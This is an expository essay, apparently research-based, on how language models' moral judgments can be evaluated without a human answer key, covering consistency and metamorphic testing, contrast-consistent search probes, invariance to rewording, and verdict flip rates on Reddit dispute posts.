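# What evaluations of language models' values can show without human ground truth

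## What a value evaluation compares a model with

A value evaluation of a language model is a test in which researchers put moral questions to the model and score its answers. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. People ask these programs for moral advice, and organisations use them to help with decisions in hiring, medicine and law, so researchers want to know how the models judge. Moral questions, unlike arithmetic ones, have no answer key that everyone accepts, so the meaning of a score depends on what researchers compare the answers with. They have used opinion surveys, moral theories, the labels of another language model, and the model's own answer to the same question on another occasion.

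Every value evaluation has five parts. The item is the question, usually a short dilemma or a survey question, and the answer is the model's response. The reference is what researchers compare that answer with. The score summarises the comparison over all the items, and the claim is what the researchers conclude from the score. Suppose the item is the footbridge case from moral philosophy, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy bystander off a bridge into its path. The model answers that pushing would be wrong. Researchers check whether this matches the reference answer, do the same for several hundred other items, and report the percentage of matches. They then say what the percentage shows about the model.

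*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides them in much the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, whose designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They chose school word problems as the task and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the right number. Most of this also applies to a benchmark made of dilemmas, but somebody has to explain where its right answers come from.

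### Three claims

The most modest claim researchers make is that a model's answers are consistent with one another. In the simplest case, the model gives the same verdict when someone asks the same question again. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a less obvious kind of consistency. They showed five models pairs of short stories, each describing the violation of a moral principle such as loyalty, care or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. They then checked whether the choices were transitive, meaning that a model that treats A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, also treats A as worse than C. This check didn't require anyone to decide which violation really is worse. Under the loosest of their three tests, the choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets. Swapping the order of the two stories changed the ranking,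 or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for the ability to weigh moral values.

Testing a claim that a model is human-like requires comparing its answers, or its reasons, with those of a specified group of people. Answers and reasons need separate checks. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected both from human annotators and from models on 500 moral scenarios. The models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but their stated reasons differed systematically from the annotators' even where the verdicts matched, with a different balance among considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

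To claim that a model is morally correct is to claim that its judgments are right by some stated standard. The footbridge case shows that a judgment can be human-like without being correct by a given standard. Most people surveyed say they would not push the bystander. Kant's ethics also forbids pushing, because it uses a person merely as a means. Certain forms of utilitarianism, the family of theories in which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, recommend pushing because five deaths are worse than one. A model that answers "do not push" therefore agrees with most people and with Kant, but is wrong by the standard of those forms of utilitarianism.

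Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish human-likeness from correctness. Let *q* be a moral question, *j* a judgment and π a population. One task is to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgments that the population would give. The other is to produce a judgment *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of a moral theory *T* and the morally relevant features of the case. Success at either task does not imply success at the other. If 80% of a population rejects pushing and 20% accepts it, a model that reports those figures has done the first task perfectly without producing any argument. A model that derives "push" from utilitarian premises has done the second task, even though 80% of the population disagrees with its judgment.

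Consistency is separate from both. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) distinguishes between assessing any decision maker externally, against a key of correct choices, and internally, by whether the choices cohere. Someone whose beliefs and values differ from those in the key can disagree with it and still be fully consistent, while someone who matches the key on one decision can violate the standard of coherence on others.

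### Three references

A human reference is a set of answers from a specified group of people, such as a national survey sample, a few paid annotators or the users of a web forum, and it shows how that group judges. A normative reference is a standard for the right answer, such as a moral theory, an expert's scoring rubric or a principle that the parties have agreed on. A model-generated reference is a label, a score or a rewritten item produced by a language model. Rewritten items are included because they affect the evaluation's result as much as labels do. For example, if a model rewords a dilemma and drops a relevant fact, a change of verdict no longer counts against the model under test.

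*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets for testing moral judgment. For each, it separately traces the sources of the scenarios (the situations to be judged) and the labels (the recorded judgments). Either can come from the web, laypeople, scholars or a language model, and most datasets mix these sources. One dataset, Scruples, takes personal anecdotes from Reddit and uses the community's verdict on who was in the wrong as the label. In other datasets, a language model labelled scenes from games or film scripts. Clausen and colleagues see a circularity in using language models' output to evaluate language models. They think it may be acceptable where the moral principles can be stated clearly, but much less so where the aim is to capture how people actually judge, as it is for most of the datasets.

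Researchers do not always use labels in a way that fits their source. ETHICS, one of the most widely reused of these datasets, contains items on utilitarianism, duty, virtue and justice, which suggests a normative reference, but crowdworkers wrote and judged many of its scenarios. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) ask of it, "Moral according to whom?" The dataset's description is rather unclear, but they take it to mean that each label rests on agreement among five to seven workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, with a later check by ten workers in India. On that reading, ETHICS provides a human reference based on a small number of people.

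### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Machine-learning researchers call the answers they score a model against the "ground truth". The term is clear for a photograph of a dog, because the label records a fact that anyone can check. In ethics, it can mean either what people judge to be right or what is actually right.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) uses the phrase in the first sense. Its ground truth is the average answer that people in each country gave to large international surveys about matters such as abortion and alcohol, and the model must say whether a behaviour is morally acceptable in that culture. A model that scores well has predicted those averages, but its own verdict, on a question that mentioned no country, might be quite different.

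LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object to moving from this sense to the other. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The data describe what people say they would choose. Treating agreement with the data as ethical behaviour means inferring what a machine ought to do from what people say, and the data do not justify that inference. They also argue that a benchmark of what is in fact right presupposes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Because philosophers dispute these assumptions, LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible.

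An opponent can reply that if there are no moral facts, human opinion is the closest thing to a standard that anyone will get. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because researchers often believe they are measuring facts of ethics, and present their results that way, when they are measuring facts about a society. That answer seems right, but it does not show that evaluating a model's ethics is impossible. Researchers can score a model against a named theory and report only that its verdicts follow from the theory, leaving open whether the theory is true. Kierans et al. and Clausen et al. both recommend this approach. When the reference is human opinion, Clausen et al. favour the term "agreement" over "accuracy".

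### Reliability and validity

In testing theory, reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not change it. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what researchers say it measures.

A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable, because if you step on it ten times in a row you get the same reading each time. But the reading is wrong, and repeating it won't reveal the error, though checking the scale with a known weight would. You can still use the scale to find out whether you have lost weight since last month, because the three kilograms cancel out when you compare the two readings. Validity thus depends on what you want to conclude from the reading. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account along these lines, in which validity belongs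 to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the instrument.

The scale also shows why an evaluation needs more than reliability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise points out that a language model benchmark can reproduce its score exactly while its items leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% presented any evidence of validity, and 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline.

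Repeating questions in a value evaluation directly tests whether a model answers consistently. If the claim is that the model judges well, agreement across the repetitions shows only that the measurement is steady. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency by counting verdicts that flip when the options are swapped, and validity by agreement with the accepted moral of a fable.

### An invented evaluation

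In a made-up example used in the later discussion, researchers give a language model, Model A, 200 moral dilemmas and ask whether the proposed act in each is permissible or impermissible. They present each dilemma three times, twice in identical words and once reworded with the same facts. Another language model, Model B, also labels all 200 dilemmas, and a panel of 101 adults from one country votes on each.

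| What the researchers compare with Model A's verdict | Matches out of 200 | Score | Claim the score bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own verdict on a repeat of the question | 194 | 97% | Consistency |
| Its own verdict on the reworded dilemma | 186 | 93% | Consistency |
| Model B's label | 180 | 90% | Agreement between the two models; anything more needs an argument |
| The panel's majority verdict | 156 | 78% | Human-likeness, for the population behind this panel |

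None of the four scores compares Model A with a normative reference, so none directly measures moral correctness. Anyone who claims that Model A's moral judgments are correct has to add a standard of correctness or argue that one of the references these scores use can stand in for it.

Mohammadi and colleagues report three measures for each of 20 models: how similar its explanations are when it answers the same question five times, what share of its explanations other models accept as valid, and how closely its ratings correlate with the World Values Survey. GPT-4 had the highest similarity of all 20, at 0.946 against 0.912 for Claude 3 Opus, and other models accepted more of its explanations (0.917 against 0.866). Claude 3 Opus's ratings correlated more closely with the survey (0.903 against 0.847). The three measures tended to rise together across all 20 models, but which of these two ranks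 higher depends on what they are compared with.

Recruiting a panel takes time and money, while a second model such as Model B can label 200 dilemmas in minutes, so researchers have good reason to want to use its labels in place of the panel's. But the two sets of labels conflict in the invented table. Model A differs from the panel's majority on 44 dilemmas and from Model B on only 20, so the two models agree with each other and disagree with the majority on at least 24. A researcher with only Model B's labels would mark Model A correct on all of these. The central question is which claims a model-generated reference can support: that a model's answers are consistent, that they resemble those of certain people, or that they are right.

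## What an inconsistency proves and what consistency does not

Software engineers often have to test a program when nobody knows what its output should be. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect the "test oracle problem". Value evaluations without a human or normative reference have the same problem, and consistency tests for language models adapt the remedy used in software testing.

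Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, explain the remedy with a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose it reports that the shortest distance from *c* to *a* is 34, which is hard to check in a large network. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must also be 34, so an engineer can run the program on the reverse journey and compare. The engineer can also pick a point *b* on the reported route and check that the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* add up to 34. If either check fails, the program has a fault, but a faulty program can pass both, for example by reporting every distance as twice its true length.

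In metamorphic testing, the engineer derives new inputs from old ones and checks a relation between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness. Once an engineer has written down a relation, a computer can generate any number of tests of it. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 tests that Terragni's group ran on three language models. They used 36 relations, one of which was that paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. Averaged over the relations, the models failed 18% of the tests.

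### Wrong at least once

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the logic formally. Let *f* be a model, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ some inputs, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ their true answers, which exist but which nobody knows. A consistency rule joins a condition *P* on the inputs to a condition *Q* on the answers:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)

If the inputs satisfy *P*, the true answers satisfy *Q*. So if the model's outputs *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ) violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not show which. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, regardless of how Argentina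 does.

In an invariance test on moral questions, *P* might be that two items describe the same act in different words, and *Q* that they have the same verdict. Somebody has to decide whether the items do describe the same act. In a directional test, *P* might be that the second act does more harm than the first and is otherwise the same, and *Q* that if the first is impermissible, so is the second.

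Fluri and colleagues ran a directional test on bail decisions, which are hard to check because no one can observe what a jailed suspect would have done if released. They took the records of 1,560 suspects and wrote ten variants of each, five with a less serious criminal record and five with a more serious one. Each variant changed one or two of four features: the current charge and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile misdemeanours and juvenile felonies. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release each person. They counted a violation whenever a worse record led to a more favourable decision.

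Fluri and colleagues found violations for 78 suspects, or 5%, with the model's randomness set to its minimum. Most of these involved an answer of "undecided", and only ten were switches between yes and no. The figures are dated, since GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, but their explanation for the low count still matters. A criminal record in this test had only a few features, so the model could apply simple rules, which are mostly consistent. They add that decisions made this way need not be legally correct.

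The design also contains a moral premise. Earlier researchers had asked whether the suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues changed the question because an extra crime might not always raise the probability of reoffending, whereas releasing someone because of a worse record seemed to them "definitely unfair and illogical". Most readers will agree, but the researchers built this norm into the test.

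Passing one consistency test is weak evidence even that a model will pass another. In a separate experiment on forecasting, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering. The share of serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

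### From flips to error rates

The number of inconsistencies in a model's answers limits how many errors it could have made, but the possible range can be wide. Suppose researchers give a model 100 pairs of equivalent yes-or-no items, and on 14 pairs it answers yes to one item and no to the other. Assume that each pair has one right answer. Then each of the 14 inconsistent pairs contains exactly one error. In each of the other 86 pairs, the model gave the same answer twice, so both answers are right or both are wrong. The total could therefore be anywhere from 14 errors in 200 answers (7%), if all 86 pairs are right, to 14 + 172 = 186 errors (93%), if all 86 are wrong.

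If a share *f* of the pairs flips, the error rate lies between *f*/2 and 1 − *f*/2. The more consistent a model is, the less we can infer from its consistency alone about how often it is right. The error rate is exactly 50% if a model flips on every pair, but could be anything from 0% to 100% if it never flips. Model A in the invented evaluation changed its verdict on 14 of 200 reworded dilemmas, so its error rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 96.5%.

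A model with so few flips may still be far from the bottom of its range of possible error rates. Suppose it errs with probability *e* on each item, independently of what it did on the other item in the pair. It then flips with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), and setting this equal to 0.14 gives *e* ≈ 7.6% or *e* ≈ 92.4%. If we also assume that the model does better than chance, its error rate is about 7.6%, near the bottom of the range. But errors of moral judgment are unlikely to be independent in this way. A model that gives too much weight to loyalty will do so in both wordings of a dilemma, just as the faulty bathroom scale adds three kilograms at every weighing. Rewording an item exposes errors that depend on the wording, but the errors that matter most may not depend on it.

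The lower end of the range depends on each pair having one right answer. When Terragni's group checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Sometimes the rewording had changed the meaning, and sometimes the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Those were ordinary language tasks such as sentiment analysis, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for ethics. But if the same share of the 14 flips were real, they would prove about nine errors instead of 14.

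### Three consistent judges

Suppose that some normative reference, no matter which, counts 80 of the proposed acts in the invented evaluation's 200 dilemmas as permissible and 120 as impermissible. Three judges assess these acts. The constant judge calls every act permissible. The reversed judge works out the correct verdict and then gives the opposite one. The crude judge calls an act impermissible if it involves a lie and permissible otherwise. Suppose also that 90 of the acts involve a lie, and that 80 of those are impermissible.

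| Judge | Flips after rewording | Moves the wrong way when the act gets worse | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Never | Never | 80 |
| Reversed | Never | Whenever the correct verdict changes | 0 |
| Crude | Never | Never | 150 |

All three have perfect scores for invariance, with accuracies of 40%, 0% and 75%.

Asking whether an act is permissible and then whether it is impermissible would catch a judge that says "yes" to everything. It would not catch the constant judge, which calls every act permissible and so answers yes and then no. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) faced a similar problem when using a computer to search for sets of labels in which each label was easy to predict from the rest. Giving everything the same label scores well by that measure, so the paper added logical rules, for instance that two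 different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct. A list of unrelated dilemmas offers no such rule, because all the acts on it might be permissible, but comparisons do, since A cannot be worse than B while B is worse than A.

The reversed judge passes every possible invariance test. Two dilemmas with the same correct verdict also have the same reversed verdict, so any test that checks only whether verdicts match will give the reversed judge the same score as a perfect one. Telling them apart requires a directional test. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a harmless injection that the patient has asked for, and the researcher then changes the story so that the nurse secretly gives a lethal one. The reversed judge goes from "impermissible" to "permissible", and the researcher marks this as a failure. That marking assumes that secretly killing a patient is worse than giving a harmless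 injection. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it is still a normative reference, though a very small one. The bail test also relies on a normative assumption, because the researchers decided that a worse record must not help. It would therefore catch a judge who released only the worst offenders, but a judge who denied bail to everybody would pass all 15,600 comparisons.

A stricter directional test, which requires the verdict to change when the facts change enough, catches the constant judge too. The crude judge is harder to catch because the result depends on which facts the researcher varies. If the researcher adds a lie to an innocent story, the crude judge responds correctly. A lie told to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding might expose it. Most people think this lie is permissible, but Kant argued that it is wrong, so a researcher who followed Kant would mark the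 crude judge's verdict as correct. As directional tests get better at separating good judges from crude ones, the norms they rely on become more open to dispute.

Wen and colleagues also found consistent but inaccurate judgment in people. They showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. The labels were perfectly consistent, meaning that nobody's choices contradicted each other, but only 60% were right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers could check the labels because the bloggers had stated their gender. Without that information, the consistency score would not have revealed the low accuracy.

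### A theorem about consistency

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved something similar to the reversed judge example about contrast-consistent search, a method that researchers were already using. The method, developed by Collin Burns and colleagues, is meant to find out what a language model knows, as opposed to what it writes, without anyone labelling which answers are true. It works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

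For each yes-or-no question, the researchers feed the model two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the activations and gives each text a probability of being true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. If the probe is tracking truth, they should add up to one. The researchers therefore train the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all the questions:

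[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model other than knowledge would satisfy this condition.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let *h* be any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two always add up to one, so the first term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second term is zero as well, even when *h* has nothing to do with truth. They also proved that, with a symmetrical version of the formula, any probe can be changed to sort the questions in any other way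 without changing its score.

The proof applies equally to moral verdicts. The rule *h* could be a Kantian's verdicts, a utilitarian's, the majority opinion in one country, or the reverse of any of these. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that representing what different political groups and cultures believe would help a language model predict text from the internet, and that each of those sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

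The theorems prove that such probes exist, but leave open whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then training probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a subtler version, a character named Alice was known to dislike companies. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search matched Alice's answers on that topic, while other methods mostly gave the correct ones. Even when a probe has found the truth, we still can't tell from the probe alone which of its two sides is "true". Burns and colleagues used labels to determine this, and checking against labels is also the only way to exclude the reversed judge here.

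Later work has examined what else makes such methods succeed when they do, without challenging the theorem. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that any yes-or-no variable should have the consistency property. When they trained probes on each term of the formula separately, average accuracy on five datasets was between 60% and 70% with the consistency term and between 81% and 100% with the confidence term, which was close to the full method. They found that the confidence term steers the probe towards whatever varies most in the activations, which in these datasets was often the feature the researchers wanted.

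To improve the search, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusts the activations so that prominent but irrelevant features stand out less. Wen and colleagues added the requirement that the model be able to predict each label from all the others. On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. But when they secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It can find only concepts that the model already connects with the question. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a similar theoretical explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that making labels cohere helps to the extent that the model has already learned the right pattern from its training text.

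Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied Wen and colleagues' method to moral judgments. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments about everyday situations, the coherent labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. This is a good result for a method that uses no human labels, but accuracy here means agreement with the crowdworkers, so measuring it required their answers. Results also varied widely by kind of question. For the smallest Llama model, the labels from the same search agreed with the ETHICS labels on 86% of everyday moral items but only 60% of utilitarian ones.

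Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on harder material. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, hoping for high confidence about the mathematics and low confidence about the politics. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task did this, and their confidence about the two was similar. The second failure is more troubling for value evaluations, because a method might give confident and coherent verdicts on questions that have no settled answer.

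### If there is no moral truth

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even when nobody knows it. That assumption is harmless for chess positions and football results, but someone can deny it in ethics. If there are no moral truths, then the true answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ do not exist, and a model that calls an act permissible on Monday and impermissible on Tuesday has not got anything wrong.

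A researcher can answer part of this objection without taking a position on moral truth. Any moral theory that gives the act a single verdict will disagree with the model on one of the two days, so the model made an error by the standard of every such theory. The researcher doesn't have to choose a theory to show this, but does have to give up the claim that the model is wrong in an absolute sense.

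Another reply is that anyone who reasons or gives advice should be consistent, whatever the truth may be. Helzner's internal standard requires a decision maker's choices to cohere. The philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, which Qiu and colleagues connect with their own work, similarly asks people to revise their general principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two no longer conflict. Someone who condemns an act when it is worded one way and approves of it when it is worded another way still has revising to do. This process gives people a reason to remove contradictions, but two people who complete it may still reach different views.

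The demand for consistency is more practical for an adviser. Suppose two people face the same decision about a dying parent and describe it to a model in slightly different words. One gets the answer that stopping treatment is permissible, and the other that it is wrong. If they compared answers, neither would accept the wording as a reason for the difference, and both would trust the advice less. Fluri and colleagues similarly consider it unacceptable for a defendant seeking bail to be better off for having committed more crimes, and this is unfair even if there is no fact about who deserves bail.

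One objection is that some dilemmas permit either verdict. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one of them, saving either seems acceptable. A model that recommends one stranger today and the other tomorrow has given acceptable advice twice, and there is no good reason to demand the same answer each time. The objection seems right for questions about what to do, but it is weaker when the question is whether an act is permissible. If the swimmer may save either stranger, saving each one is permissible, and a model that switches to "impermissible" has made a mistake. To apply here, the objection needs harder cases, in which reasonable people disagree about whether an act is permissible and nothing settles the matter. Abortion and assisted dying may be such cases. A model that changes its verdict on them may not have given any verdict that anyone could show to be unreasonable.

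An adviser might still owe people a steady answer in such cases, or at least an honest one. Picking at random between two acceptable options can be fair, as in a lottery for scarce medicine, but when a verdict depends on wording, whoever writes the question can influence the result. The honest answer would be that both verdicts are defensible. A test that accepts only "permissible" or "impermissible" excludes that answer, and will record a flip in a model that might have said the same thing both times if offered a third option.

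## Which changes should leave a moral verdict unchanged

Researchers can run an invariance test without knowing the right verdict on a dilemma, but someone has to judge that two versions of the dilemma are morally the same. Suppose researchers reword a story about a broken promise and the model's verdict flips. They can count the flip as an error only if the rewording kept every fact that matters morally, such as the reason for breaking the promise or the harm that followed. For some programs, mathematics establishes that two inputs must give the same output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. Since *x*² always equals (−*x*)², the program is faulty if its answers for 3 and −3 differ. Stories have no such rule, so deciding which facts matter is a moral judgment,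 and people with different moral views will make it differently.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues state this condition in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then asked again after adding material that should not matter, such as incidental details or an unrelated chat. A program compared the two lists. They argue that their method needs neither new human data nor a language model as judge. This is true of the scoring, but GPT-5.4 wrote the incidental details, and two experts had to check a sample of them for relevance. The experts agreed almost completely, so the judgment was probably easy in these cases, but the method still needed people to judge the details, if not the models' answers.

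Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) faced the same kind of decision in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*. They placed short, unrelated stories before moral questions, some pleasant (a picnic) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). They excluded stories about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from ordinary duties. In hard dilemmas, the remaining stories changed the probability that a model would choose a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Three of the four models were small.

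Kilov and colleagues used the same stories and found that the features their models listed changed little. The two results are compatible, because a model can list the same features twice but weigh them differently. Researchers therefore also have to decide whether the verdict or the reasons should stay the same.

### From punctuation to social pressure

Changes to punctuation and to the order of the options are the safest to assume should leave a verdict unchanged. No serious moral theory makes an act permissible because "permissible" is option A, so a verdict that flips after such a change counts against the model with hardly any further argument. The exceptions are accidents, such as a typo that makes an important word unreadable.

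Paraphrase is a little riskier, because two sentences can describe the same event and still differ morally. "He killed the intruder" and "he murdered the intruder" describe the same death, but the second already contains a verdict. Cho and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary language tasks, where the question determines whether two words are interchangeable. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" leaves a question about a building unchanged, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise a model's rating of how positive the review is.

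A change in the narrator's point of view can alter the evidence even when every event stays the same. Suppose a man writes, "My girlfriend screamed at me for no reason." A careful reader takes this as his side of the story. In the third person, "His girlfriend screamed at him for no reason" reads as an established fact. A sensible judge might withhold blame in the first version and blame the girlfriend in the second. Researchers can make the two versions equivalent by telling the model to treat every statement as true, but then they no longer test how it handles the one-sided accounts people give when they ask for advice.

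The race or sex of the people in a story should usually make no difference to the verdict. If a landlord evicts a tenant for not paying rent, a verdict that depends on the tenant's race is good evidence of prejudice. But suppose a donor funds a scholarship for black students only, and researchers change "black" to "white". People who think race should never count in such decisions will expect the same verdict on both scholarships, while people who think the first scholarship helps make up for past exclusion will expect different verdicts. Researchers who require the same verdict are taking a side in this dispute, so they cannot simply swap the words throughout a dataset.

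Whether a change in relationship should alter the verdict is even more contested. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child, even though the drug is just as illegal and the illness just as severe. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally may see no difference in what is right, while many other people think that parents have special duties to their children. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 dilemmas and found that replacing a stranger with someone close made them about 12 percentage points more likely to favour breaking a moral rule. The respondents treated the relationship as relevant, but this doesn't settle whether it should affect the verdict.

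The last kind of change adds social pressure. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the narrator confronts their spouse about meeting an old friend, and the altered version adds, "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." The confrontation is the same in both versions. But those people may know the couple or have heard details that the post leaves out, so their opinion could be evidence that the narrator behaved worse than the post suggests. Since they may also be wrong, one reasonable judge could ignore the sentence and another could give it some weight, which makes it hard to say that the verdict must stay the same.

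### When a model writes the new versions

Researchers who need thousands of altered items often ask a language model to write them. If nobody checks the items, a change of meaning introduced by that model looks like an inconsistency in the model under test.

Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand (967 by another count in their paper), sampled evenly across the models, tasks and relations in their experiment, and found that only about 60% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the rewriting step, which had changed the text too much when the output should have stayed the same, or too little when it should have changed. Others arose when the program that compared the outputs treated two answers with the same meaning as different. For the more complex rewrites, they used Hermes 2, one of the three models under test, which they had not formally validated for rewriting.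 Terragni considers false alarms hard to avoid because language is ambiguous.

Repeating the test does not remove bad rewrites. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until they had ten results for each. Of the failures caused by a bad rewrite, 46% occurred all ten times, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. This makes sense, because if the rewrite changes the meaning, a good model should answer it differently from the original every time. A researcher who kept only the most repeatable violations would risk collecting bad rewrites.

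Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples show the same problem in moral stories. They told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to delete one non-essential sentence from each post. In a post discussing body image, it deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four tested models changed their verdicts. A reader might well need those facts to judge a dispute about someone's body. Another post is about an old gaming chair that the narrator's ex had given them. In the original, the narrator needed the chair, and the ex told them to keep it after the breakup. The third-person version printed in the paper omits the need and the breakup, though both bear on whose chair it is.

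Two people checked 100 of the nearly 30,000 altered posts, and both judged that the central conflict survived in all 100. But one noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that only one post was on both lists, so at least one of them saw an unintended change in 26 of the 100. Most of these changes were probably harmless, such as a shift in tone, but the low agreement suggests that even people looking for unintended changes find it hard to decide what counts as one.

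A model-written item can also hide an error. Suppose the rewriting model and the model under test both treat a morally relevant fact as irrelevant. The rewriting model leaves the fact out, the tested model's verdict stays the same, and the test counts this as a pass. Using a different model as the writer, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, protects against this only if the two models don't overlook the same facts.

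### Flip rates in Reddit disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, and Gemini wrote 11 altered versions of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether the post gave too little information. Each model judged the original post three times, and its most common verdict was the baseline. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the posts.

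| What changed | Examples | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Deleting a sentence; changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person; removing Reddit's terms from a first-person story | 24.3% |
| Persuasion | Adding self-criticism, self-justification or other people's opinions | 10.8% |
| Order of the answer | Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
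| Place of the instructions | Moving them to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task | 22.5% |
| No instructions | Sending only the story and inferring a verdict from the reply | 55.0% |

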